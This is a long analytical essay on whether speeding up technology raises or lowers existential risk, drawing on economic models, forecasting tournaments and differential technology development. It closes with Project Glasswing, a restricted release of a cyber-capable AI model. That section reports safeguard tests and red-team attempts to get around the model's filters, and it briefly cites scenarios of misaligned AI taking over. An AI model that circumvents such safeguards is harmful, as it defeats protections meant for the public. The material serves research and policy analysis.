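In another version of the paper, released in December, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) ask what rate of technological growth would minimise the total risk. They conclude that this rate is "typically positive and may easily be high", and that below it, people can have both more consumption and less risk by speeding up. They add that if hurried experiments are disproportionately dangerous, there may be a limit to the safest rate, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk (quoted by Web Smith in *Strategy*, 2PM's column for business readers, 2026).

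Even if the safest speed is above zero, it may be slower than the current one. In the example with 50 dangerous years and a step that carries a 10% risk, if the transition risk grows in proportion to speed, the total risk at s times the original speed is a/s + b × s, where a is the original state risk and b the original transition risk. The total is lowest when s is the square root of a/b. With a state risk of 1% a year, a is about 0.50 and b about 0.105, so the safest speed is about 2.2 times the original. With a state risk of 0.1% a year, a is about 0.05, so the safest speed is about 0.7 times the original.

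Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that permanent stagnation makes catastrophe certain, because any constant risk eventually leads to one. They point out that returning to 1924 technology might lower the risk for a while, but people would then have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again. Smith goes further and argues that a pause only lengthens people's exposure to danger.

At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, a temporary pause of ten years adds about a 1% chance of catastrophe, so it makes sense if researchers can use the time to cut the risk of the next step by more than that. Even permanent stagnation at that rate would leave humanity an average of 1,000 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that if γ is below 1, acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy by bringing forward a permanent rise in the hazard rate.

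### When acceleration backfires

The case for speed is weaker if safety improves at a pace that doesn't depend on technology. Suppose the hazard rate at time t is A/(1 + t)^2, where A is the level of technology, which makes the world more dangerous, and the denominator represents laws and institutions that slowly make it safer. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the hazard rate added up over all time is finite, so humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely. If people speed technology up so that A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and that chance falls to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a general version of this example.

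Acceleration can also increase the total risk through transition risk. In what Jones calls the "Russian roulette" model, each advance carries a fixed risk, so speed makes no difference and only stopping helps. If the yearly risk rises more than proportionally with speed, acceleration increases the total unless people respond with more safety work. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that, with a good enough response, acceleration can lower the total instead. With the values in their simulation, acceleration after the peak would reduce transition risk even if the yearly risk rose with the fourth power of the speed.

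That surprisingly strong result relies on safety measures that cover many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new viruses is one such measure, since a single network can detect an accident at any of several laboratories, whereas every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the formula exaggerates the effect, and they do not offer it as a full account of transition risk.

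Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main results also concern a balanced acceleration, in which vaccines advance as much as the tools for designing pathogens. Pethokoukis nevertheless used their 2024 paper in *AI acceleration* to warn that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all". This does not follow from the model, because a government could slow AI without slowing vaccines or solar panels. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies and does not support views such as the one in Andreessen's manifesto. In their model, growth makes people safer largely because it leads to stricter regulation.

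### Whether the danger will pass

The time of perils is a period in which humanity can destroy itself but cannot yet protect itself well. If that period never ends, faster progress cannot bring a safe future sooner. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that people who think existential risk is high often assume, without giving good evidence, that it will soon fall.

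He uses a simple calculation to show how much depends on the assumption. Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century. Its expected future is then only four more centuries, and halving the risk this century adds the value of just half a century. If the risk instead drops to 0.1% per century after two centuries at 20%, the expected future is about 640 centuries. If it drops only to 2%, the expected future is about 33 centuries. The case for an enormously valuable future therefore requires the risk to become very low and stay there.

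Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument that this will happen, according to *Summary*, an outline of his paper. He objects that in Aschenbrenner's early model the danger came from consumption, whereas the worst risks plausibly come from advancing technology. A society that cares less about consumption would then have no strong reason to become safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their later model withstands this criticism, and that model does tie the hazard rate directly to technology. But it requires that people can always contain the danger with the extra output that technology brings. Thorstad doubts something close to this, and it would be false if a cheap weapon had no affordable defence.

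A commenter on the 2019 draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* pointed out another objection, that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest and may do so however rich they are. The United States and the Soviet Union both became much richer between 1950 and 1980, while their combined nuclear arsenals grew from a few hundred warheads to more than 50,000. Wealth may make people value safety more without giving them any way to make their rivals disarm.

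Present spending also looks far below what a good planner would choose. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, found that in most of the scenarios he considered, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI would be worthwhile, even if future generations counted for nothing. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million on reducing all existential risks, roughly a ten-thousandth of 1% of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this estimate is much too low, since it leaves out the cost of regulations and of work that reduces risk but has other main aims. But even 100 times as much would be only about a hundredth of 1% of output.

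### If progress suddenly speeds up

The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model adjusts safety policy the moment technology changes. Real governments are slower, and even the successful response to CFCs took 22 years. If technology advanced ten times faster, a delay that long would see as much progress as 220 years at the old pace.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would produce a century of technological progress in a decade. If laws and treaties still took as long to make as they do now, safety would follow a fixed timetable and faster progress would raise the total risk of catastrophe.

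One reply is that AI would speed up safety research too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that people who expect rapid growth also expect a more valuable future, which gives them a reason to protect it before the growth arrives. Forethought recommends preparing by designing new institutions early and removing the bureaucratic obstacles that stop governments from using advanced AI. These measures would help most with work that computers can do. Governments would still need to trust each other enough to sign a treaty, and faster research does not create that trust.

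The effect of speed also depends on who is racing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving each company more resources always makes artificial general intelligence arrive sooner, but it can either raise or lower the risk of disaster.

### Ord on the end of the story

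Even if faster progress didn't change the chance of catastrophe, it could change when the catastrophe happens. Ord made this point in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), where he imagines every kind of progress, including science, institutions and moral norms, happening one year earlier.

Suppose humanity has three years left, worth 1, 2 and 3, for a total of 6. If it starts a year more advanced and the end date stays the same, the years are worth 2, 3 and 4, for a total of 9. The end date would stay the same if the cause were an asteroid, which arrives on the same day however advanced people are. But if humanity will destroy itself with a technology it invents at a certain stage of progress, starting a year ahead also brings the end a year closer. The remaining years are then worth 2 and 3, for a total of 5. People reach the better years sooner, but they lose the year worth 1 and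 gain no later year to replace it.

Ord argues that even a perfect record of past improvement cannot show whether faster progress is good, because the answer depends on how humanity will end. He does not claim that progress is bad or that either ending is more likely. He allows that progress may be better than stagnation, particularly if a society that stops advancing tends to decline. Someone who thinks the present year brings more harm than good, perhaps because of factory farming, might also be glad to skip it.

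*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* replies that people should act as if the end is fixed. A civilisation that survives its own inventions has probably spread widely and governed itself wisely, so its future is worth much more. In the three-year example, advancing progress gains 3 if the end is fixed and loses 1 if it is self-inflicted, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a fixed end is above 25%. If the final year were 10 times as good as the present one, a 10% chance would be enough. The paper concedes that self-inflicted ends might be 15 times as likely as fixed ones, in which case the final year would have to be more than 16 times as good. Haste might also make a self-inflicted end more likely.

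Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work suggests another reply, because Ord's self-inflicted end is a transition risk. With state risk, skipping a year avoids its danger but also loses its value. If the hazard rate is 0.1% a year, skipping a year avoids a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everything that follows. Advancing progress is then worthwhile if the future after that year is worth more than 1,000 times as much as the year itself. If every later year were exactly as good and as dangerous as the skipped one, the future would be worth exactly 1,000 times as much and the gain and loss would cancel out, so faster progress helps only if later years will be better or safer.

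Their 2025 conference slides conclude from this that people who care mainly about the near future may have more reason to slow technology down than people who care about the distant future, because acceleration can raise the risk in the next few decades even when it lowers the total. But Bostrom's book notes that people alive today will die within about a century anyway unless technology prevents it, so some of them may prefer to take the risk.

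## Weighing the benefits of faster science against its dangers

The earlier test for hurrying also applies to science as a whole. Speeding up science is worthwhile only if the benefit, b, exceeds p × V, where p is the added probability of catastrophe and V is the value of the future that would be lost. The test is easiest to use when b and V are both measured in years of the world's present welfare.

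If b is 0.1, the benefits are worth about five weeks of everyone's present life. Someone who values the future at 100 years should then accept an added risk of up to 0.1%, while someone who values it at 10,000 years should accept at most 0.001%.

### What a year of science is worth

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, quantified this trade-off by asking what would happen if the world paused science for one year. A pause would delay new medicines and economic growth, but also the day when terrorists and other small groups could engineer viruses far deadlier than natural ones. Clancy left out the danger from AI itself, because companies drive AI research, while universities still make most fundamental discoveries in biology.

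He explains the logic with a family. A couple have a child on the day such viruses become possible, and that child will later have a child too. From that day, everyone runs an extra risk d each year of dying in an engineered pandemic. An earlier one-year pause in science would have spared the child one year of that risk. If the child dies, the grandchild will never exist, so the pause saves 2d lifetimes on average. But the pause also deprives the grandchild of a year's worth of discoveries, which would have added about 0.13% to lifetime welfare through higher income and 0.26% through longer life. The gain and loss are equal when 2d is 0.39%, so science should continue if d is below about 0.2% a year.

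The full model adds up welfare for the whole world. Clancy estimates that research takes about 20 years to produce new technology in rich countries and another 54 to reach the average person. An engineered virus would cross borders within weeks, so the harm can come decades before the benefits. He assumes that the danger begins around 2038. A year of science raises all later incomes by 0.25% and accounts for 56% of a normal year's gain in life expectancy. One year of healthy life counts for as much as raising 200 people's incomes by 1% for a year. He also assumes a 2% chance each year that advanced AI, a nuclear war or something else changes the world so much that past trends no longer help predict the effects of science. The model doesn't count benefits after that point.

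In Clancy's preferred version of the model, a dollar spent on science does about 69 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year, provided engineered pandemics never happen. If they raise annual mortality by 0.13%, the benefits disappear. A simpler version, in which better health makes the population grow faster forever, puts the return at 331 times and the break-even rise in mortality at 0.15%. The assumption about population growth therefore greatly changes the return but hardly affects the break-even risk.

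A rise of 0.13% would mean about 10 million extra deaths a year, roughly the number that *The Economist* attributed to the Covid-19 pandemic in 2021. Science would be a bad investment on these grounds only if a disaster of that size happened every year.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Clancy took his estimates of the danger from a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The rest were mostly experts on particular risks, such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI.

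Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters then discussed their forecasts with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and everyone could revise their answers. Next, the organisers merged the groups so that superforecasters and experts could argue with each other. Finally, each merged group saw the other groups' forecasts and arguments, and its members could revise their answers once more. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the task.

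The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions with answers due by 2024 or 2030. They could not wait until 2100 to score the long-range questions, so for those they rewarded people who correctly predicted what other participants would say. They also paid bonuses for persuasive arguments.

The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance, and the median expert a 10.25% chance, that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of the world's people within a five-year period by 2100. For human extinction from any cause by 2100, the medians were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views during four months of paid argument.

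To turn these answers into annual risks, Clancy adjusted for the chance that AI or some other catastrophe would transform the world first. He then looked for a jump in risk that fitted the forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100. The superforecasters' answers imply that engineered pandemics will raise annual mortality by 0.0021%, and the experts' imply 0.0385%, both well below the break-even level of 0.13%. Even the experts' figure only lowers the return on science from 69 times to 48 times.

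The experts and superforecasters disagree more about worse outcomes. The experts' forecast is about 2.5 times the superforecasters' for a pandemic that kills 1% of people, but 18 times for the rise in annual mortality and more than 140 times for the annual risk of extinction. The most alarming number in the model comes from only 14 biosecurity experts.

### Why extinction overturns the result

A pandemic that kills 1% of people causes a large but limited loss. Extinction also destroys everything that would have come later, including any benefits beyond the period for which Clancy counts the benefits of science. His results imply that a year of science is worth 0.02 to 0.03 years of present welfare in his preferred version, and 0.11 to 0.15 in the simpler one. Faster science is worthwhile only if the value of the future is no greater than these figures divided by the extinction risk of one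 extra dangerous year.

| Forecasts used | Annual extinction risk | Largest V, preferred version | Largest V, simpler version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.00016% | 19,000 years | 91,000 years |
| Domain experts | 0.023% | 95 years | 470 years |

Even slight optimism about the future puts its value above 95 present years. Clancy considers a world with a constant population and incomes that grow by 1% a year. Its whole future is worth about 95 present years if people discount later welfare at 1.4% a year, and about 19,000 if they discount it at 0.05%. At the 1.1% rate that the US government recommended in 2023 for its longest-term decisions, that future is worth about 130 years, which is enough to make faster science a mistake if the experts' forecasts are right.

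The superforecasters' limit is much harder to reach, but not absurdly so. The economist Tyler Cowen said he expected about 10 billion people to live on Earth for centuries, though not for 50,000 years. If people became ten times as rich, each year would count as about 2.2 present years under Clancy's formula, and about 9,000 years of such a future would exceed the limit.

V also has no natural upper limit. Clancy points out that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of settling the galaxy, with a billion times today's population for billions of years, would be worth at least a million years of present welfare. Anyone who accepts that figure should reject faster science under either set of forecasts. But the same reasoning would rule out almost anything with the slightest chance of causing extinction, which is a good reason not to base the decision on such remote possibilities.

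### Which forecasters to believe

Clancy gives the superforecasters a three-in-four chance of being right. His best argument is that the higher forecasts seem to reflect general pessimism. The third of participants who worried most about AI gave a 0.14% chance that an asteroid, a supervolcano or another natural cause would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. The third who worried least gave 0.01%, even though AI doesn't make such disasters more likely. Pessimists may also be more likely to become experts on catastrophic risk. Participants who best predicted other people's answers, and so perhaps best understood their arguments, also tended to give lower risks.

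He also cites a 2014 report in which experts forecast the number of biological attacks from 2013 to 2022. Their middle estimates added up to 2.75 attacks, but apparently only one took place.

The tournament's results have since weakened his case. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than a simple rule that extended current trends. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

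Both groups also underestimated AI, the superforecasters more badly. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July of that year. This error is relevant to pandemics because most people lack the expertise to make biological weapons, and AI can supply some of it. In another study that the institute published in 2025, the median expert thought that the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of these experts had not expected AI to do this before 2030, but it had already done so in a test in 2025.

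None of this shows that the higher forecasts of extinction are right. Participants' accuracy on the early questions had no clear relation to their views on long-term risk. How a question is worded may matter more than who answers it. When the institute asked members of the public to estimate the risk of extinction as odds ("1 in 1,000") instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. The experts were also unusual. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% dropped out, compared with 19%.

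People who are unsure which group to believe should not choose a limit halfway between the two. Even Clancy's one-in-four chance that the experts are right makes the average extinction risk about 0.006% a year. At that risk, faster science does more good than harm only if the future is worth less than about 480 years.

Clancy has two other reasons for favouring faster science. He sees a 50% chance that scientists have already made the discoveries needed for engineered pandemics, in which case a pause would come too late. He also sees a 50% chance that faster science would shorten the dangerous period by bringing defences sooner. Researchers can change direction quickly, as they did when Covid-19 became the subject of about 5% of new papers after May 2020. Multiplying the remaining 50% in each case by the probability that the experts are right gives a 6% chance that they are right and faster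 science makes extinction more likely.

He declines to multiply that 6% by the value of the future because he distrusts models that go so far beyond experience. Doing the calculation anyway raises the limit on V to about 1,900 years. The limit would be higher still, or disappear, if faster science made extinction less likely in some of the other cases.

Better research might also make each dangerous year safer, but it would have to reduce the risk of extinction by much more than it reduces ordinary mortality. If the world has a 2% chance of changing completely each year, the dangerous period lasts 50 years on average. Starting it a year early therefore raises the total risk by about 2%, and research would have to cut the yearly risk of extinction by 2% to compensate. Clancy estimates that a year of science reduces ordinary mortality by only about 0.26%.

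He concludes that funders should speed up science and reduce its risks as separate projects. He makes an exception for unusually dangerous fields such as gain-of-function research, which gives organisms new or stronger properties and can make a pathogen more dangerous.

### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considered AI, which Clancy had left out. In his first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% but also carries a risk of extinction, and people choose when to stop.

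Whether people should accept a risk of extinction in exchange for faster growth depends on how much they value being alive. Estimates for the United States put the value of a year of life at around $250,000, about six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, so 10% growth is worth it. If the risk is 2%, the equivalent loss is 12%, which is more than the growth adds, and people should stop at once.

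In Jones's first model, the length of the future makes no difference. Extinction would destroy every later year, but growth enriches every later year too, so a longer future raises the harm and the benefits in the same proportion. In Clancy's model, the benefits of science stop counting when the world changes, while extinction also destroys whatever comes after that. V is therefore very important in Clancy's results but drops out of Jones's first model.

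If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, people use the AI until they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. If γ is 1 (log utility), each doubling of income adds the same welfare. People then use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

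Jones's second model has a one-time risk of extinction instead of a yearly one. People can adopt AI and face the whole risk immediately, or never use it. The table shows the highest risk they should accept.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

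Infinite consumption adds little to welfare when γ is 2 or 3, because welfare has an upper limit and rich people are already near it. Longer life adds far more. In the last column, AI cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Another century of life does not lose value as another million dollars does, and people can weigh a lower risk of dying from disease directly against a higher risk of dying from AI.

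This is the strongest economic argument for taking a large risk with AI, and it holds even when future generations count. When Jones gave the distant future much more weight, the acceptable risk rose above 90% if AI halved the death rate. If the same number of people are born every year and each lives twice as long, the population eventually doubles, and so does total welfare. A planner who cares only about the total would therefore accept up to a 50% chance of extinction.

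Many people would reject that bargain because they do not think a larger population makes up for the risk of extinction. Jones notes that in his models a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people disagree.

The model also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. At a death rate of 1% a year, about 9.5% of people now alive would die during a ten-year delay, compared with 4.9% if AI had halved the rate. If they care only about survival, the delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about five percentage points.

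### Paying for safety

Jones had also left out spending to make AI safer, which his 2025 paper examines. In the United States, preventing one death is estimated to be worth around $10 million. At that rate, people would each pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of dying, which is more than annual US GDP per person. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output to reduce a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

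He bases his figure of at least 1% of GDP a year on this reasoning. In the United States, 1% would be roughly $900 per person, which would be worthwhile if it lowered everyone's risk of death by one in 11,000. The main uncertainty is whether the money would achieve even that, since safety research that does not work is worth nothing, however large the danger.

### Growiec and Prettner's stricter limits

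In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) imagine an AI that takes over the most important decisions in the economy and government. If its goals match human interests, consumption grows by perhaps 30% a year instead of 1.75%. If they do not, everyone dies at once. With a discount rate of 3%, a planner who wants the best for humanity accepts a risk of extinction of up to 45% when θ, their name for γ, is 1. The acceptable risk falls to 0.28% when θ is 1.5 and to about 0.001% when it is 2.

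These limits are far lower than Jones's, mainly because they assume that people already consume far more relative to their needs. In Jones's model with γ at 2, Americans consume seven times the amount at which life would have no value. Growiec and Prettner's figures fit their formula only if people today consume about 47,000 times that amount, so further growth would add almost nothing to the value of their lives. They describe that amount as minimum subsistence, but the average American consumes only about 40 times the World Bank's poverty line of $3 a day. With a ratio of 40, the same formula gives limits of about 10% when θ is 1.5 and 1.4% when it is 2. The acceptable risk still falls steeply as θ rises, but the tiny limits depend on the implausible ratio of 47,000.

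Even the looser limits may be lower than the actual risk. Growiec and Prettner break the risk into four steps: whether such an AI arrives, whether it takes over, whether its goals are wrong from the start and, if they are not, whether they later go wrong in a way that people cannot correct. If each step has a 50% chance, the risk of catastrophe is 19%. That is above every limit in this model for θ of 1.5 or more, but below the 29% that Jones's planner accepts when γ is 2 and AI also halves the death rate.

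Growiec and Prettner add that no such planner will make the decision. A few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably make it, and they may be much more willing to gamble than the people whose lives are at stake.

### What drives the answers

Many of the details in these models hardly affect the results, but a few assumptions change them greatly. If the danger of engineered pandemics began next year instead of in 15 years, the break-even mortality in Clancy's simpler version would fall only from 0.15% to 0.13%. But using the experts' forecasts instead of the superforecasters' lowers his limit on the value of the future about 200-fold. Raising γ from 1 to 2 cuts the risk that Jones's planner accepts from 35% to 5%. The value of the future could be anything from a century of present welfare to millions of years of it.

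Evidence can narrow some of this uncertainty. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, and studies of what people pay for safety as they grow richer help estimate γ. But the value of the long future is largely an ethical question, so people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether to speed up science.

Clancy's figures are also averages for science as a whole, so they cannot show which fields a funder should speed up.

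## Developing protective technologies before dangerous ones

Funders usually choose between fields rather than deciding how fast science as a whole should go, and their choices affect which technologies arrive first. Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, by funding the protective ones, delaying the dangerous ones, or both.

Suppose a dangerous technology is due in 10 years and the defence against it in 16, and the world runs a 1% risk of catastrophe in each year that it has the technology but not the defence. The total risk over those six years is about 6%. If all research goes twice as fast, the gap shrinks to three years and the risk to about 3%. If funders instead bring the defence forward by four years and regulators delay the dangerous technology by two, both arrive in year 12 and the risk disappears. This assumes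 that the defence works completely and that people install it as soon as it exists.

Bostrom proposed the idea in *Existential Risks* in 2002. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent a technology with large commercial potential from ever appearing, but that people could influence the order in which technologies arrived. He argued that they should try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to come early and the means of biological warfare to come as late as possible.

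It is hard to decide which technology to develop first when the same one is both a danger and a defence. A superintelligence might kill everyone, or it might protect people from engineered pandemics. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guesses that an AI built that year would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research lowers that risk by about one percentage point. Ord's estimates for all other dangers add up to about 9% over a century, or less than a tenth of a point a year. On these numbers superintelligence should come late, though it should come early if safety research lowered the risk by only a twentieth of a point a year.

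### Safety technologies, defences and substitutes

In *Differential technology development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned Bostrom's idea into a principle for governments and funders. They separate technologies that increase risk from three kinds that reduce it. A safety technology makes the risky technology itself less harmful, a defensive technology protects people from its effects, and a substitute provides the same benefit with less risk. For fossil fuels, equipment that captures carbon dioxide at a power station is a safety technology, a sea wall is a defensive technology, and a solar panel is a substitute.

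Sandbrink and colleagues' main precedent for developing protective technologies first is low-emission energy. Governments subsidised solar panels long before they could compete with coal, and the price of panels fell by about 90% in the 2010s. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that the principle can help even when a harmful technology is already widespread. But the world still burns far more coal than it did in 2000, so a cheap substitute does not by itself remove the danger.

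The principle requires people to predict what a technology will do and to be able to change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible. Prediction would have failed with CFCs, which seemed a safe substitute for poisonous refrigerants. The principle is therefore most useful against dangers that people can already describe, such as engineered pathogens.

### Buterin's defensive accelerationism

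A month after Andreessen's manifesto, Vitalik Buterin agreed with much of it in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wrote that technology has brought enormous benefits and that even a decade of delay does great harm. But he argued that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that companies trying to maximise profit will not find the best directions on their own. Externalities are one reason. A school that installs better air filters also protects its pupils' families from infection, but the families don't pay for the filters, so schools buy too few.

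Buterin called his alternative "d/acc". The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised or differential. He favours four kinds of defence:

- Physical defence on a large scale helps communities survive wars and disasters, for instance with local supplies of energy and food.
- Defence against disease includes vaccines, air filtering and early detection of new viruses.
- Cyber defence protects computers and data, partly through cryptography.
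- Information defence helps people judge what is true. One example is the system on the social network X that lets users attach corrections to misleading posts.

He argues that societies where defence is easy are more likely to stay free, because small groups and countries do not need a powerful protector. This distinguishes d/acc from Bostrom's global surveillance, which depends on a protector that nobody could resist.

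Buterin has since added measures in case superintelligence arrives before the defences do. In a January 2025 essay, he proposed making the users, deployers and developers of AI liable for the harm it causes. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's AI computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. In July 2025 he criticised "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. He objected that the scenario gives the leading AI vast new powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve.

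A defence can make an attack more likely. A country with a perfect missile shield could strike first without fearing retaliation, which is why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. Vaccines and air filters carry less of this risk if everyone can get them, but if only one army had a vaccine, that army might be tempted to release the disease.

### Von Neumann's objection

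Another objection predates the idea. In *Can we survive technology?*, von Neumann (1955) argued that new technology had always extended the area that people's actions affected, and that by the 1950s this area was close to the whole Earth. He expected growing instability, but he did not think people could prevent it by holding back the harmful technologies.

In the main passage, which Clancy quotes, von Neumann wrote that the parts of technology and the sciences behind them are so intertwined that only halting all progress would stop the harmful parts. Useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He knew this from military research, where he said secrecy lasted "perhaps half a decade", and he expected any division between useful and harmful subjects to break down within ten years. He had examples from his time in government.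 Engineers had spent most of the nuclear reactor's short history using it to make plutonium for bombs, and were now adapting it to generate electricity. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States.

In the extract in *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, von Neumann recommends only day-to-day or year-to-year measures rather than a general remedy, "along [a] sequence of small, correct decisions".

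He was probably right about basic science but wrong about many finished products. Knowledge of how viruses enter cells helps people design both vaccines and weapons. But a respirator or a network that checks sewage for new viruses is almost useless to an attacker. Differential development is therefore easier late in the process, when engineers are building something for a particular use.

Clancy replies that the strategy could still work on von Neumann's own figures. If a dangerous technique can be held back for five years, and advanced AI might transform the world soon, those years could be very valuable. Their value depends on whether defenders can use them to build and install a defence. Five years is enough if that takes three, but only a quarter of the time needed if it takes twenty.

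### Project Glasswing

A recent case in computer security shows what defenders did with a months-long lead. Most large programs contain vulnerabilities, mistakes that let an outsider crash the program or take control of it. An attacker has to find one and write code, called an exploit, that takes advantage of it. The program's maintainers have to find it too, write a correction called a patch, and persuade users to install it.

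On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave it to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool.

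Because the same model was both dangerous and protective, Anthropic could not separate the dangerous techniques from the useful ones, so it restricted who could use the model. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this a "differential access program". Its political drawback is that a private company decides who receives protection first. In 2023, Buterin asked people on three social networks whether they would rather see a dangerous technology monopolised or delayed by ten years. Large majorities chose delay, whoever the monopolist was, though his followers are not a representative sample of the public.

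Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It also predicted that many rivals would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

A week later, nine weeks after the project began, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Separate AI systems check requests to it and pass any that concern hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Glasswing's partners received a version without the restrictions on hacking, so they would keep their advantage after the release as long as the safeguards held. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way around the safeguards and found none, but Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial.

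By October Anthropic had replaced the single list of partners with three levels of access for security professionals. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes a test of another model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 50 attack tasks. The safeguards stopped all 50 for ordinary users and 46 for people approved for defensive work. They stopped none for people approved to stage mock attacks, and the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. Much of the protection therefore depends on checking who the users are.

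### How large the lead was

Outside reviewers agreed that Mythos Preview was a real advance, but mainly in writing exploits, one of the two skills an attacker needs. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of them measuring that skill, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. If other models stayed on that trend, they would have caught up around November 2026.

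The gain in finding vulnerabilities is less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on the search. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability. If older models could find most of the flaws, attackers could have used those models too, and the partners had a shorter lead in finding flaws than in exploiting them.

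The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports a significant improvement, particularly in multi-step simulated attacks. The institute could not tell whether the model could break into well-defended systems, as Quinn reported.

### Whether the lead was long enough

According to The Hacker News, Anthropic counted at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities found by the partners between April and July, and another 5,500 from its own scans of open-source software. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and the public record of fixes is poor.

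In *Project Glasswing: An initial update*, published on 22 May, Anthropic wrote that it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to check its claims.

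Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has since followed Anthropic's public ledger of open-source flaws. As of September, he counted 202 fixes out of 26,153 findings (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity, 2026). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings, or 0.6%, by November. Most of those findings had never reached a maintainer, because people had to check them first. Even among the roughly 5,100 distinct flaws that Anthropic had reported, the ledger showed only about 4% as fixed. It gained 15 fixes between the two counts, and at that pace maintainers would need more than 50 years to fix the rest of the reported flaws.

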